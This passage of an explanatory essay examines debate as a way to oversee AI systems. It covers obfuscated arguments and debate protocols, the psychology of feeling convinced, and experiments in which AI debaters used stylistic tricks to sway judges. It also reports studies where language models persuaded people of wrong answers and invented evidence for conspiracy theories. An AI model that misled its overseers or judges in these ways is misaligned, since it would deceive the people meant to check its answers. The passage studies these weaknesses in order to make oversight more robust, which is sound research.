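The soundness part is weaker than it looks, because the proof shows that a suitable Bob exists without giving a usable way to find him. It constructs Bob's numbers by repeatedly correcting them wherever Alice could spot an error. Nobody could run that procedure, since each correction requires knowing the truth, so Bob would have to be found by training. The bound on his computing also includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per split. That factor is about a billion for ten subclaims and about 10^89 for the 99 published papers in the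 social-science example, so the result is meaningful mainly for arguments with a few subclaims at each level.

The original version of the theorem defined stability using conditional probabilities, which made the main proof wrong. The July 2026 version uses the definition above, which is based on how likely each subclaim is to be wrong on its own. Three researchers who had found and fixed the error joined as co-authors.

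Brown-Cohen and Irving report in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) that a claim with enough independent pieces of evidence always has an argument that is stable in the original sense. But to find such an argument, someone has to know that the evidence is independent, and they ask whether a human judge could tell this even for three pieces of evidence.

### The 2026 protocol

In 2026, Li and colleagues replaced Bob's probabilities with a calculation and a random choice. This is the protocol from the social-science example, in which Alice can lose for resting her case on 50 papers out of 99. One round goes as follows:

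1. Alice splits the claim into subclaims and says which are true. Her answers have to add up to what she said about the claim itself.
2. Bob works out ρ for her argument. If it is above an agreed limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using weights that come out of the same calculation, and the next round is about that subclaim.

After the last round, the judge answers the remaining question, and Alice wins if she gave the same answer. Bob's calculation is easy for a majority vote, and he gives equal weight to every subclaim that Alice says supports her.

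If Alice's main answer is false, each round has at least a 1/ρ chance of landing on another false answer, provided the previous round did. Over *d* rounds, Bob catches her with a probability of at least 1/ρ^*d*. In the stable nine-part example, that is one time in eight over three rounds, so 35 repeats would catch her about 99% of the time. For the argument that needs all nine subclaims, the same catch rate would take about 3,400 repeats, so the judge would do better to read all 729 endpoints.

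Li and colleagues prove that honesty is a dominant strategy for both sides, meaning it is a best choice whatever the other side does. In prover-estimator debate, the strategy Bob needs to defeat a dishonest Alice depends on how she plays, possibly in complicated ways, so he may have to change his strategy when training changes hers. In the 2026 protocol, the same strategy for Bob works against every Alice. Li and colleagues expect this to make training much more stable.

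The new protocol's guarantee also holds for each individual question, so repeated debates about any false answer will expose it with high probability. Prover-estimator debate keeps Alice honest on average, but she can still be wrong on a small share of questions.

The protocol still covers only the same problems as prover-estimator debate, which are those that Alice can split into subclaims she can answer, with a low ρ at every split. This leaves out near-tied votes and long proofs that need every step.

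Li and colleagues also show that no protocol of this general type could do better. If the debaters can learn about human judgement only by asking questions, Bob and the judge together need at least on the order of ρ^*d* answers to check an argument, even if they can see all of it. Li and colleagues call the protocol instance-optimal because it comes close to the minimum for each argument, not only the hardest ones.

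Using a single AI system wouldn't help either. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that a judge questioning one system can't efficiently check every computation that relies on human judgement. The reason is much the same, since the judge has to check every answer when the result depends on all of them.

To get past the limit, researchers would have to know something about how people reach their judgements, beyond the answers they give. Some classical results use this kind of knowledge about computer programs, obtained by examining the code, but Li and colleagues find it implausible that anyone could do the same with a person. They also suggest making more use of Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, which their protocol hardly uses.

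### How much of the practical worry remains

Beth Barnes, commenting under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, was impressed by the mathematics but did not think it should much change anyone's mind about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Barnes also found the phrase "avoiding obfuscation" in the paper's title a bit misleading. The 2026 version keeps the title, but its abstract describes the protocol as mitigating the problem.

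Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case sketch, asked why the new work shouldn't be a substantial update. In Pfau's view, it shows that obfuscated arguments should be a problem only for completeness, meaning they could stop debate from establishing some true claims but need not let false ones win. Pfau expected this to be news to most people who knew about the problem. Pfau also asked whether Barnes's real objection was that proving a suitable Bob exists is too weak to matter in practice.

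Barnes replied that the problem had always been one of completeness. The 2020 post asked how to tell certain honest arguments from dishonest ones, and anyone can achieve soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Barnes did not think the new protocol solved the examples in that post.

Barnes is right that soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a judge who rejects everything has it. The newer protocols also give a rule for which long arguments a judge can accept. The remaining disagreement is about how many true claims that rule leaves out. If it leaves out many, a model in training would get no reward for correct answers that it could defend only with an unstable argument.

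When another commenter, Thomas Kwa, asked for a claim that might have no stable argument, Barnes pointed to proofs and to any other argument in which errors can accumulate. Barnes was describing the original definition, which did not allow errors to grow from one level to the next. The corrected definition allows them to grow by a factor of ρ, but when a claim depends on all its subclaims, using that definition takes as much work as checking everything.

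Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that the arguments people care about will be either stable or checkable by computer. Mathematical proofs are unstable, but debaters could write them in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Scientific claims usually rest on a lot of noisy evidence, so they may well have stable arguments. Legal contracts, the leading example in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, fit neither description. The paper mentions companies and governments that lost millions because of a misplaced comma. Whether a contract is sound can depend on every clause, and no computer can check a clause whose meaning depends on human judgement.

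One reason Barnes thinks the problem might still be manageable is that it may rarely come up. The 2020 recipe may not work for every false claim, and honest debaters may usually be able to find a compact, stable argument. Barnes thinks the people in the OpenAI experiments may have argued badly and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. A possible exception is a model that has learned to translate a language from a lot of text in it, without any example translations. It may translate a sentence correctly without having any argument for the translation that a person could follow. A commenter under *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* thought that even in this case a liar might soon run into contradictions.

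The other possibility is a protocol that reveals whether the debaters would know where to look if there were an error. Mathematicians can often see quickly whether a lemma in a proof is right, but nobody can see which range contains a factor of RSA-2048. A judge who could tell these situations apart could also trust some long, unstable arguments, but none of the three protocols makes this possible.

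A commenter called Gurkenglas asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the theory assumes both have the same knowledge and similar computing power, as two copies of one model would. If Alice were a stronger model, she could steer the debate in ways Bob couldn't counter. The 2026 protocol is less vulnerable to this, because Bob chooses at random and his chance of catching a false answer is the same however clever Alice is.

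Buhl and colleagues' safety case requires, among other things, that there be no obfuscated arguments, and in 2025 they relied on a forthcoming protocol that they believed would meet this requirement. UK AISI still lists several theoretical questions about prover-estimator debate as open, including whether Bob could again make counterarguments, as in the original proposal, without reintroducing obfuscation.

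There is very little evidence about how often obfuscation happens. The OpenAI team didn't measure it, and according to Irving, later experiments on scalable oversight have been too small or too weak to detect it. Barnes would rather see a few experiments that test whether well-trained judges who study each case in depth reach the right answer very reliably. An experiment that tests only whether debate beats a baseline needs many cases, so each one has to be cheap to run and shallow.

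Pfau suggested a test of how often stable arguments exist. The debaters, but not the judge, see a textbook's proof of theorem X, and they argue about whether it uses theorem Y. A dishonest debater could offer a different but correct proof, so the judge would have to consider which proof a textbook author would find natural. Pfau chose the task because it resembles giving research advice, and said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like there.

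## How reliable is the feeling of being convinced?

Each protocol described so far ends with a judge accepting or rejecting something, even if only one step of an argument. A judge can check some steps by calculation, but has to decide most of them by whether a claim or an inference feels right. Psychologists have studied that feeling for decades, mostly with logic problems, trivia and puzzles, where they can check people's impressions against known answers. They have found that the feeling depends partly on the quality of an argument and partly on other things, such as whether the person has heard the claim before.

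### Believable conclusions

All flowers have petals, and all roses have petals, so all roses are flowers. Many people call this argument valid, although the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. The same reasoning would prove that all cats are dogs, since both have fur. People accept the argument about roses because they already know that roses are flowers, a tendency psychologists call belief bias.

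*Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) gives figures from a classic experiment by Evans and colleagues. Participants read syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion, and said whether each one was valid. The table shows how often they said yes.

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 92% | 46% |
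| Invalid argument | 92% | 8% |

When the conclusion was believable, participants accepted valid and invalid arguments equally often (a ratio of 92/92, or 1), so their acceptance was no evidence that an argument was valid. When it was unbelievable, they accepted valid arguments about 5.8 times as often as invalid ones (46/8), so their acceptance was evidence of validity.

For about thirty years, most psychologists took results like these to mean that people reason better about conclusions they don't believe. One explanation was that people accept believable conclusions without much thought and look for faults only in the others.

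Another possibility is that a believable conclusion makes every argument for it seem stronger by about the same amount. Suppose people accept any argument that seems strong enough. If a believable conclusion makes nearly all arguments seem strong enough, people will accept valid and invalid ones about equally often, even if the valid ones still seem stronger to them.

To find out which explanation was right, Trippas and colleagues reanalysed 22 studies in which 993 people had rated arguments on a six-point scale, from very sure it was invalid to very sure it was valid. On average, people distinguished valid arguments from invalid ones about equally well whether or not they found the conclusion believable. A believable conclusion raised the ratings of both kinds. The averages and spreads that Trippas and colleagues estimated imply roughly how often a valid argument would seem stronger than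 an invalid one:

| Which conclusion is believable | Chance that the valid argument seems stronger |
|---|---|
| Only the valid argument's | 86% |
| Both or neither | 74% |
| Only the invalid argument's | 60% |

So people can tell good arguments from bad ones to some extent, as they did when evaluating their own disguised arguments in the experiments by Trouche and colleagues. But the middle row seldom applies to a debate, because a judge who finds one of the two competing answers plausible will usually find the other less so. The bottom row describes the debates in which an honest debater most needs the judge's help.

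It can be reasonable for people judging an argument to rely on their beliefs, because background knowledge is evidence about whether the conclusion is true, though not about whether the argument is valid. But it is a mistake to count that knowledge again alongside their verdict, which already reflects it.

People also differ in ways the averages don't show. In earlier work, Trippas and colleagues found that people of higher cognitive ability did distinguish valid from invalid arguments better when the conclusion was unbelievable, while those of lower ability did not. Choosing clever judges might therefore help least with falsehoods that sound plausible. *When fast logic meets slow belief* suggests that belief bias may come from a mix of two strategies, one based on validity and a more common one based on belief. If so, developers might gain a lot by finding or training judges who rely on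 validity.

### Repetition and ease of processing

People rate repeated statements as truer than new ones, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Repetition usually has no connection with a claim's truth, unlike believability, which has at least some. In a typical experiment, participants read a list of statements whose truth they are unlikely to know, then later rate the truth of a second list that mixes statements from the first with new ones.

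In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for small studies with weak results that seemed to be missing from the literature, they estimated that repetition raises truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations (95% interval 0.30 to 0.44). At that size, a repeated statement would get a higher rating than an equally plausible new one about 60% of the time.

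The effect of repetition was 0.46 for true statements and 0.33 for false ones, and the difference was not significant once Ye and colleagues allowed for other differences between the studies. Repetition therefore makes people more convinced without making them better at telling true from false. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and found that more repetitions made the statements seem truer. Ye and colleagues cite studies in which the effect persisted when participants were paid for accuracy, and even when they knew the relevant facts.

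The usual explanation is that people find repeated statements easier to process and take that ease as a sign of truth. This is often reasonable. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* points out that a coherent and valid argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one. But repetition and clearer print also make a claim easier to process, and people notice the ease more readily than its cause. Hassan and Barber suggest that people learn to rely on ease because it often accompanies truth in everyday life. Consistent with this, researchers have reversed the illusory truth effect by getting participants to associate ease with falsehood.

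According to a newer theory, repetition strengthens the links in memory between the concepts in a statement, which makes the statement seem more coherent. Both explanations could be right. If either is, a debater could make a claim more convincing by restating it, without giving the judge any new reason to believe it.

Judges in a debate may have some protection, because they know from the start that they have to decide what is true. Ye and colleagues found that the effect depended heavily on what participants did when they first saw a statement:

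| Task at first sight | Effect of repetition, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Judge whether the statement is true | 0.10 |
| Do something unrelated, such as rate how interesting it is | 0.42 |
| Only read or listen | 0.47 |

The interval for the first row includes zero. In some of the studies, the protection seems to wear off after about two days, so it may not help a judge who returns to a long dispute the following week.

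People also resisted repetition when they had some indication that a particular statement was false. On average, they rated the repeated statement 0.18 standard deviations less true than a new one. Labelling a statement false had no reliable effect, while telling participants at the end of the first phase which statements were false had a large one. These comparisons rest on only a few results each. A general warning that some of the statements might be false made no detectable difference.

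These results favour debate over a single adviser, since an opponent can say which claim is false and explain why. But in the experiments, the corrections came from researchers who knew the answers. A dishonest debater can call a true claim false, and the judge may then doubt it.

### The feeling of insight

The best evidence for trusting a feeling of conviction comes from puzzles. Sometimes a solution comes to mind all at once, with a burst of pleasure and certainty. Psychologists call this an aha moment. *Normative Data for 84 UK English Rebus Puzzles* describes experiments by Salvi and colleagues on word associations, anagrams, picture puzzles and fragmented drawings. In all four, solutions that came with a feeling of insight were correct more often than solutions people reached step by step. Other researchers found the same when they asked people to explain magic tricks.

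Salvi and colleagues think that an insight usually comes complete or not at all, whereas people who are working through a problem may run short of time and guess. If so, some of insight's advantage comes from bad guesses in the comparison group, and insight would be a less impressive guide when people have plenty of time.

*Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true* (Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues, 2022) provides figures that show how well an aha moment indicates a correct answer. In the first of two large samples, participants solved 37% of the anagrams and had aha moments on 36% of them. The figures imply that they solved about 64% of the anagrams that gave them an aha moment and 22% of the others. An aha moment was therefore about 3 times as likely on an anagram they solved as on one they didn't. In the second sample, it was about 2.3 times as likely.

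False insights occur too. *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming* reports two experiments that reliably produced them by getting people to think about a topic, then showing them an anagram that looked like a related word but wasn't one. False insights were weaker than true ones, and *What about False Insights?* also found that correct solutions brought more pleasure and certainty than incorrect ones. A strong feeling of insight is therefore better evidence of a correct answer than a weak one, at least when nobody has deliberately induced it.

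Laukkonen and colleagues tested whether an aha moment could also make people believe an unrelated claim. They wrote 15 claims that nobody can prove or disprove, and replaced the last word of each with an anagram. For example, participants saw "Free will is a powerful" followed by the letters "oinliusl". They had 15 seconds to solve the anagram, then saw the full claim, with "illusion" at the end, and rated its truth from 1 to 12.

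In the first sample, participants rated claims 7.21 on average when they reported an aha moment and 6.35 when they didn't. In the second, the averages were 7.34 and 6.52. Both differences are about a quarter of a standard deviation. They also appeared when Laukkonen and colleagues looked only at correctly solved anagrams, so the effect wasn't just due to solving the anagram.

However, cause and effect could run the other way in this comparison. Someone who already thinks free will is an illusion may find the missing word more easily, making an aha moment more likely. A second experiment addressed this by randomly assigning people to groups. One group solved each anagram as part of the claim and rated the claim straight away, giving an average rating of 6.94. Another group solved the anagram on its own and saw the claim ten seconds later. Their average was 5.98, almost the same as for people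 who rated the claims before solving any related anagram.

Laukkonen and colleagues conclude that an aha moment affects belief in a claim only if the two coincide. The experiment can't show whether the wait itself made the difference, because the second group also solved the anagrams without seeing the claims. Either way, it suggests that a judge who feels sudden understanding should check what caused the feeling before giving a verdict.

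Another reason to be cautious about applying this research to debate is that people in the puzzle experiments had insights about solutions they found themselves, and nobody was trying to win them over. A debater chooses which clues the judge sees and in what order, so it can build up to a moment when everything seems to fit. The puzzle experiments don't show how often an insight produced this way is correct.

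### Altering one side's style in AI debates

Liu and colleagues, who found that stylistic tricks swayed the judges of AI debates, used four short detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each model described the case, argued its side and then gave a rebuttal. Both had to stick to facts from the story.

The researchers produced one ordinary debate for each story, then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal in one of four styles: adding supporting detail, using technical-sounding language, relying on facts from the opening, or using faulty reasoning. They altered the side accusing the culprit as often as the side accusing the innocent suspect, so a judge couldn't tell from the style who was guilty. They made two versions for each combination of story, style and side, which gave 64 altered debates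 in addition to the 4 ordinary ones.

Each of the 369 people in the analysis judged one debate without seeing the original story. They earned a 50-cent bonus for picking the culprit. The overall shift toward the altered side was 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2).

The estimates for the individual styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant. Each style had only about 75 judges, so the results can't show which styles work.

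Liu and colleagues also selected the altered debates for persuasiveness. They showed each one to six AI models and kept it only if at least one model moved toward the altered side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore don't measure the effect of average jargon or padding. But training would also select for persuasiveness, with far more attempts, so the selection makes the experiment more like the situation that worries critics of debate.

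The comparison with ordinary debates is less clear than the overall result. The table shows how often people chose the side that spoke first.

| Which side the researchers altered | Judges | Chose the first speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 72 | 70.8% |
| First speaker | 148 | 66.9% |
| Second speaker | 149 | 49.7% |

The 8.6 points are half the difference between the last two rows. Altering the second speaker's style seems to have helped that speaker a lot. Altering the first speaker's style didn't help compared with leaving the debate alone, but the top row has only 72 people, so a modest benefit could have been missed.

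Judges did poorly even without the alterations. They were right about 52% of the time across all the debates, and about 51% in the ordinary ones. They chose the first speaker 63% of the time when that speaker was right and 59% when that speaker was wrong, a likelihood ratio of about 1.07. Liu and colleagues attribute this preference for the first speaker to an advantage in speaking first. But the order was fixed within each story, and the side accusing the culprit went first in only two of the four. Part of the preference could therefore come from the stories themselves, if the innocent suspect looked guiltier in some of them.

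The task was deliberately hard, because the innocent suspect in each debate was the one earlier readers had most often thought guilty. Undecided judges are the easiest to sway, so the same styles might have less effect in a debate that gave people better grounds for a verdict. But if a judge would normally be right 60% of the time and only the false side used such a style, a shift of 8.6 points would cut accuracy to about 51% and the likelihood ratio from 1.5 to 1.06.

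In debate training, both sides could learn these styles. The main danger is that some, such as faulty reasoning, might help false claims more than true ones. Liu and colleagues altered only one side at a time, so they didn't test what happens when both sides use these styles.

### Whether judges noticed

After giving their verdicts, participants read the researchers' description of bias and said whether they had noticed any. About 55% of those who had read an altered debate said yes, but so did 49% of those who had read an ordinary one. Only 30% of those who had read an altered debate correctly named the altered side, and 11% correctly named the style.

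People who identified the altered side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the style may have helped them resist it. But the question came after the verdict, and people who had just rejected one side's case may have been more willing to call that side biased. Those who identified the altered side were also no more accurate, at 52% against 51%. If they did discount the altered speech, they presumably did so whether it was right or wrong.

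Experience didn't help. People who said they were familiar with the style they had seen were just as likely as others to side with it. Those who knew detective stories well were right 42% of the time, while those who knew them least were right 58% of the time, but this difference was barely significant and was one of many that Liu and colleagues examined. The most confident judges were right less than half the time.

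These results are evidence that learning about common tricks isn't enough to protect judges. Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges a checklist that covers the evidence, the logic and the replies to each objection. They cite research on courtroom judges that supports such aids, but they haven't tested the checklist in AI debates.

### Checking an adviser that is usually right

In the detective experiment, the judges had no reason to trust one side more than the other. By contrast, people who supervise an AI system often already know its answer and know that it is usually right. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) examines whether these supervisors can still find the system's mistakes. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and give more weight to information that supports what one already believes.

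They recruited 106 freelancers in Britain and gave each of them 48 questions over several weeks. The questions were about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Each had two possible answers. For each question, participants went through the same steps:

1. They said how likely they thought each answer was.
2. They read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was in fact right on 36 of the 48.
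3. They gave a new probability.
4. They spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using generative AI.
5. They gave a final probability.

Half of the participants also received six questions from GPT-4 meant to guide their research. They ended up 73% accurate and the others 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Anyone who accepted every answer from GPT-4 would have scored 75%. So 16 hours of research per person produced no improvement over deferring to the model, although people did much better than they would have by guessing.

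More surprisingly, on the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, participants on average became more confident in its answers after researching them. They did respond to the truth to some extent, since their odds on GPT-4's answer grew by a factor about twice as large when it was right as when it was wrong. But people who weigh their findings well should, on average, lose confidence in a false answer.

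Several participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model. Whether that is good evidence depends on how likely they were to find a contradiction if there was one. Suppose someone starts out 75% confident in an answer, and a search would never turn up a contradiction to a correct answer.

- If a search would expose a wrong answer 90% of the time, finding nothing should raise confidence to about 97%.
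- If it would expose a wrong answer only 30% of the time, finding nothing should raise confidence to about 81%.

Participants' searches were probably closer to the second case. Experts judged that only 39% of the guiding questions for the 12 wrong answers would have led a non-expert toward the right answer. The participants may not have known how weak their searches were, because people who don't know a subject also don't know what a thorough search would find.

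Confirmation bias may be only part of the explanation. Language models learn from material much like what participants found online, so the same misleading source could have led both to a wrong answer. With only 12 wrong answers, a few such questions could shift the average substantially.

Recchia and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that is closer to debate. They had 192 people discuss difficult questions with a language model, and first showed half of them arguments for both answers. The model alone was 75% accurate. People who saw the arguments were 73% accurate, not significantly different from the model alone, and people who didn't were 69% accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a longer version of the work by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, reports that seeing both arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong. Arguments for the other side may therefore make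 people less deferential to the model, even if they don't improve overall accuracy.

In an earlier, more encouraging experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people working with a language model did better than either the model or people alone. Recchia and colleagues examined the transcripts for the factual questions and found that participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. They suspect that many people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise deferred to the model. Difficult questions probably also led to longer conversations, so the message counts alone can't confirm this explanation. If Recchia and colleagues are right, the advantage will disappear once models know everything their supervisors know, because the supervisors will have nothing left to correct.

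### When the feeling is informative

According to one theory of insight, the Eureka Heuristic, an idea feels right when it fits what a person already knows, including things they can't put into words. If so, the feeling should be about as reliable as that knowledge. This would explain why insight works well for anagrams, since nearly everyone knows the words, and why research helped Recchia's participants so little, since they knew almost nothing about surgery or Lojban. Scalable oversight is meant for questions like those, where the person judging knows little about the subject.

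The reliability of the feeling also depends on whether the question has a definite answer. *The Aha! Glow* (McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed diaries in which 45 physicists and 53 professional writers recorded their most creative idea each day for two weeks. The participants noted whether each idea had come with an aha moment and rated its creativity from 1 to 7. Six months later they rated the same ideas again.

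| Ideas | Rating at the time | Rating six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Physicists, with an aha moment | 3.98 | 4.45 |
| Physicists, without | 3.16 | 3.80 |
| Writers, with an aha moment | 5.07 | 4.59 |
| Writers, without | 3.95 | 4.33 |

At first, the writers rated their aha ideas 1.12 points higher than their other ideas. After six months the gap had shrunk to 0.26. For the physicists, the gap shrank only from 0.82 to 0.65. McGuinness and colleagues take physics to stand for problems with one right answer and writing for problems with many acceptable ones. The two groups differ in other ways too, and both were rating their own work. But a laboratory experiment in the same paper points in a similar direction. On an open-ended task, ideas that came with stronger insights were somewhat more creative by an objective measure, and the people who thought of them rated them much higher.

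If the same is true of judges, feeling convinced will be a better guide in a debate about a calculation than in one about which research plan is more promising. But developers can often check calculations in other ways, so they would need a judge's impression less in the debates where it is most reliable.

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell suggest, though only as an intuition, that debate may work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail for those below it. The psychological evidence suggests this is too simple, because the same people who reason fairly well about one conclusion will accept a bad argument for another that they find more believable. A threshold would have to depend on both the judge and the question.

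Judges may do better when they focus on physical evidence. Among participants who explained their verdicts on the detective stories, those who mainly cited physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the others 46%. Most of that difference came from a story about a stolen diamond necklace, in which 29 of the 34 people who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. In a story about a missing quarterback, people who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest, so relying on it isn't a dependable rule.

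In the necklace story, the useful evidence was a set of heel marks in the carpet. Many of the people who got it wrong noticed instead that a colonel's baggy suit had pockets large enough to hide the necklace. The accusation feels convincing because the pockets make it easy to picture him as the thief, even though they would have been just as large if he were innocent.

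## Do true claims persuade people better than false ones?

The judges of the detective stories heard both sides, so their verdicts can't show how convincing either case would have been alone. Researchers can measure the truth advantage directly by having one AI system persuade people unopposed and deciding at random whether it argues for the true side or the false one. Consultancy also works this way. In experiments by Michael and colleagues, judges who heard human advisers were right 74% of the time, but they couldn't read the story the questions were about, which makes them different from people who already have some opinion or knowledge of their own.

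### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 888 people took a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers. Of these, 180 took it alone. The others chatted about each question with a partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant. A random draw decided whether the partner argued for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for right answers, and human partners earned money for persuading them to choose the answer they argued for.

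| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Paid people |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz takers agreed when the partner argued for the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Quiz takers agreed when the partner argued for the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Change in accuracy, partner arguing for the right answer | +12.2 points | +7.8 points |
| Change in accuracy, partner arguing for the wrong answer | −15.1 points | −7.8 points |

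The last two rows compare accuracy with the 70.2% scored by people who took the quiz alone. Accuracy was 82.4% when Claude argued for right answers, which is lower than you would expect from the agreement rate, so the two halves of the table are best read separately.

Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders for both right and wrong answers, but its lead was larger for wrong ones. Quiz takers were about 1.9 times as likely to agree with Claude when it was right as when it was wrong, compared with 2.4 times for human persuaders. Agreement with Claude was therefore weaker evidence that an answer was right. Averaged over right and wrong answers, the human persuaders did not change quiz takers' accuracy, while Claude lowered it by about 1.5 points.

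Most quiz takers would have chosen the right answer anyway, which makes the truth's advantage look large in the first two rows. As Liu, Salvi and colleagues acknowledge, people who start at 70% have only 30 points to gain and 70 to lose, which may be why the last two rows seem to show no advantage. One way to allow for this is to compare the share of wrong answers that persuaders corrected with the share of right answers that they changed to wrong ones. On balance, Claude corrected about 41% of the answers that would have been wrong and changed about 22% of those that would have been right. For the human persuaders, the shares were 26% and 11%. On this measure the truth was about twice as persuasive, perhaps because many of the people who were wrong had only been guessing and were easy to persuade.

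In a follow-up with partly different questions, accuracy started at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3 raised it by 8.3 points when arguing for right answers and lowered it by 17.5 points when arguing for wrong ones. It did better than the first study's human persuaders only when arguing for wrong answers.

### How sure the listener was

In their repeated-advice experiments, Jones and colleagues measured how sure people were before anyone tried to persuade them. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first three experiments, their answers were correct about half the time before the discussion, so they had as much room to improve as to get worse.

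The earlier comparison between advisers that had always been right and advisers that had always been wrong doesn't test whether true claims are more persuasive, because both groups argued for a false answer in the conversation where persuasion was measured.

To compare true claims with false ones, Jones and colleagues pooled conversations in which the adviser's track record had no bearing on whether its current claim was true. In 677 conversations where a language model disagreed with the participant, it succeeded 81% of the time when its answer was true and 71% when it was false. That is a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. The advantage also depended on how sure people had been of their first answer, on a scale from 0 for a guess to 100% for certainty. These are estimates from the statistical model that Jones and colleagues fitted:

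| Confidence in first answer | Model succeeds with a true answer | Model succeeds with a false answer | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | 1.3 |

Nearly all of the difference came from people who were already right. When they were confident, they were much harder to talk out of their answer than when they were unsure, while people who were wrong gave way almost as easily when confident as when unsure. So the truth advantage came mostly from people keeping right answers they already had.

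A researcher who used only one kind of question could therefore mistake the result for a general rule. In the first two experiments, the last conversation was about a question on which the participant had been especially unsure, with an average confidence of 21% to 23%. In the first experiment, the model succeeded 76% of the time with true answers and 82% with false ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the fourth experiment, average confidence before the last conversation was 90%, and the model succeeded 78% of the time with true answers and 63% with false ones.

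The questions were also unusually tricky. People were wrong in 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence. Confident people are probably right more often than that on most everyday subjects, so more people could resist a false claim, and the overall truth advantage would be larger. But people gave only 21% of their answers with that much confidence, and they tend to ask AI systems about things they don't know.

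The advantage seems to depend on hearing reasons. In the third experiment, some participants saw only a one-line hint naming an answer. When they got no feedback and the adviser disagreed with them, they adopted true hints 25% of the time and false ones 32%. Under the same conditions, those who had a conversation instead adopted true answers 81% of the time and false ones 48%. Each adviser was right in all four of these early rounds or in none, so the gap could reflect the adviser's track record. That is unlikely, because a good record didn't help advisers in the final round when people got no feedback.

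Some of the advantage of true claims came from models conceding when they had to defend false ones. They gave up their position in 8% of those conversations, but in only one of the 1,467 in which they had to defend a true answer. They conceded 54% of the time when defending the false answer that a sourdough starter that doubles every day reaches half its tenth-day size on day 5 (it does so on day 9). Concessions were rare in the pooled conversations. Excluding them still brought the overall truth advantage just below statistical significance, but the effect of confidence remained.

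Human advisers in the fourth experiment had a larger truth advantage than the model, GPT-5, succeeding 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones. Most of this advantage came from advisers who had to argue against their own original answer. They succeeded 74% of the time when the assigned answer was true and 26% when it was false. Those who argued for their original answer succeeded 56% and 43% of the time. People may be bad at defending what they think is false. A persuasive AI system need not share that weakness. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations.

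### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The average rating in the first experiment was 55. A language model then argued for or against the theory, and the participant rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so the model was nearly always on the true side when it argued against a theory.

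| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two rows, the difference between the two directions was not statistically significant. The three newer models in the table were allowed to invent evidence. The false side did better with two of them, and the true side did better with Gemini, so the true side had no consistent advantage on average. In the first experiment, participants also rated the arguments for conspiracies as stronger than those against (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5) and said they had learned more new information from them.

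Large changes of mind were more common in the direction of truth. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the model's case against a theory lowered their belief by at least 40 points, while 7% of those who heard its case for one raised their belief by at least that much. Part of this gap may come from the scale, because nobody who started below 40 could fall by 40 points and nobody who started above 60 could rise by 40. If starting beliefs were roughly normally distributed, with the spread that the published effect sizes imply, this limit ruled out a large change for about a tenth of the people who heard the case against a theory and a third of those who heard the case for one. Allowing for that would narrow the gap to roughly 18% against 10%.

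Corrections worked well. After participants had heard the case for a theory, the researchers told them that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, their belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. This is encouraging for methods that let an opponent reply, although these participants already knew which side to trust.

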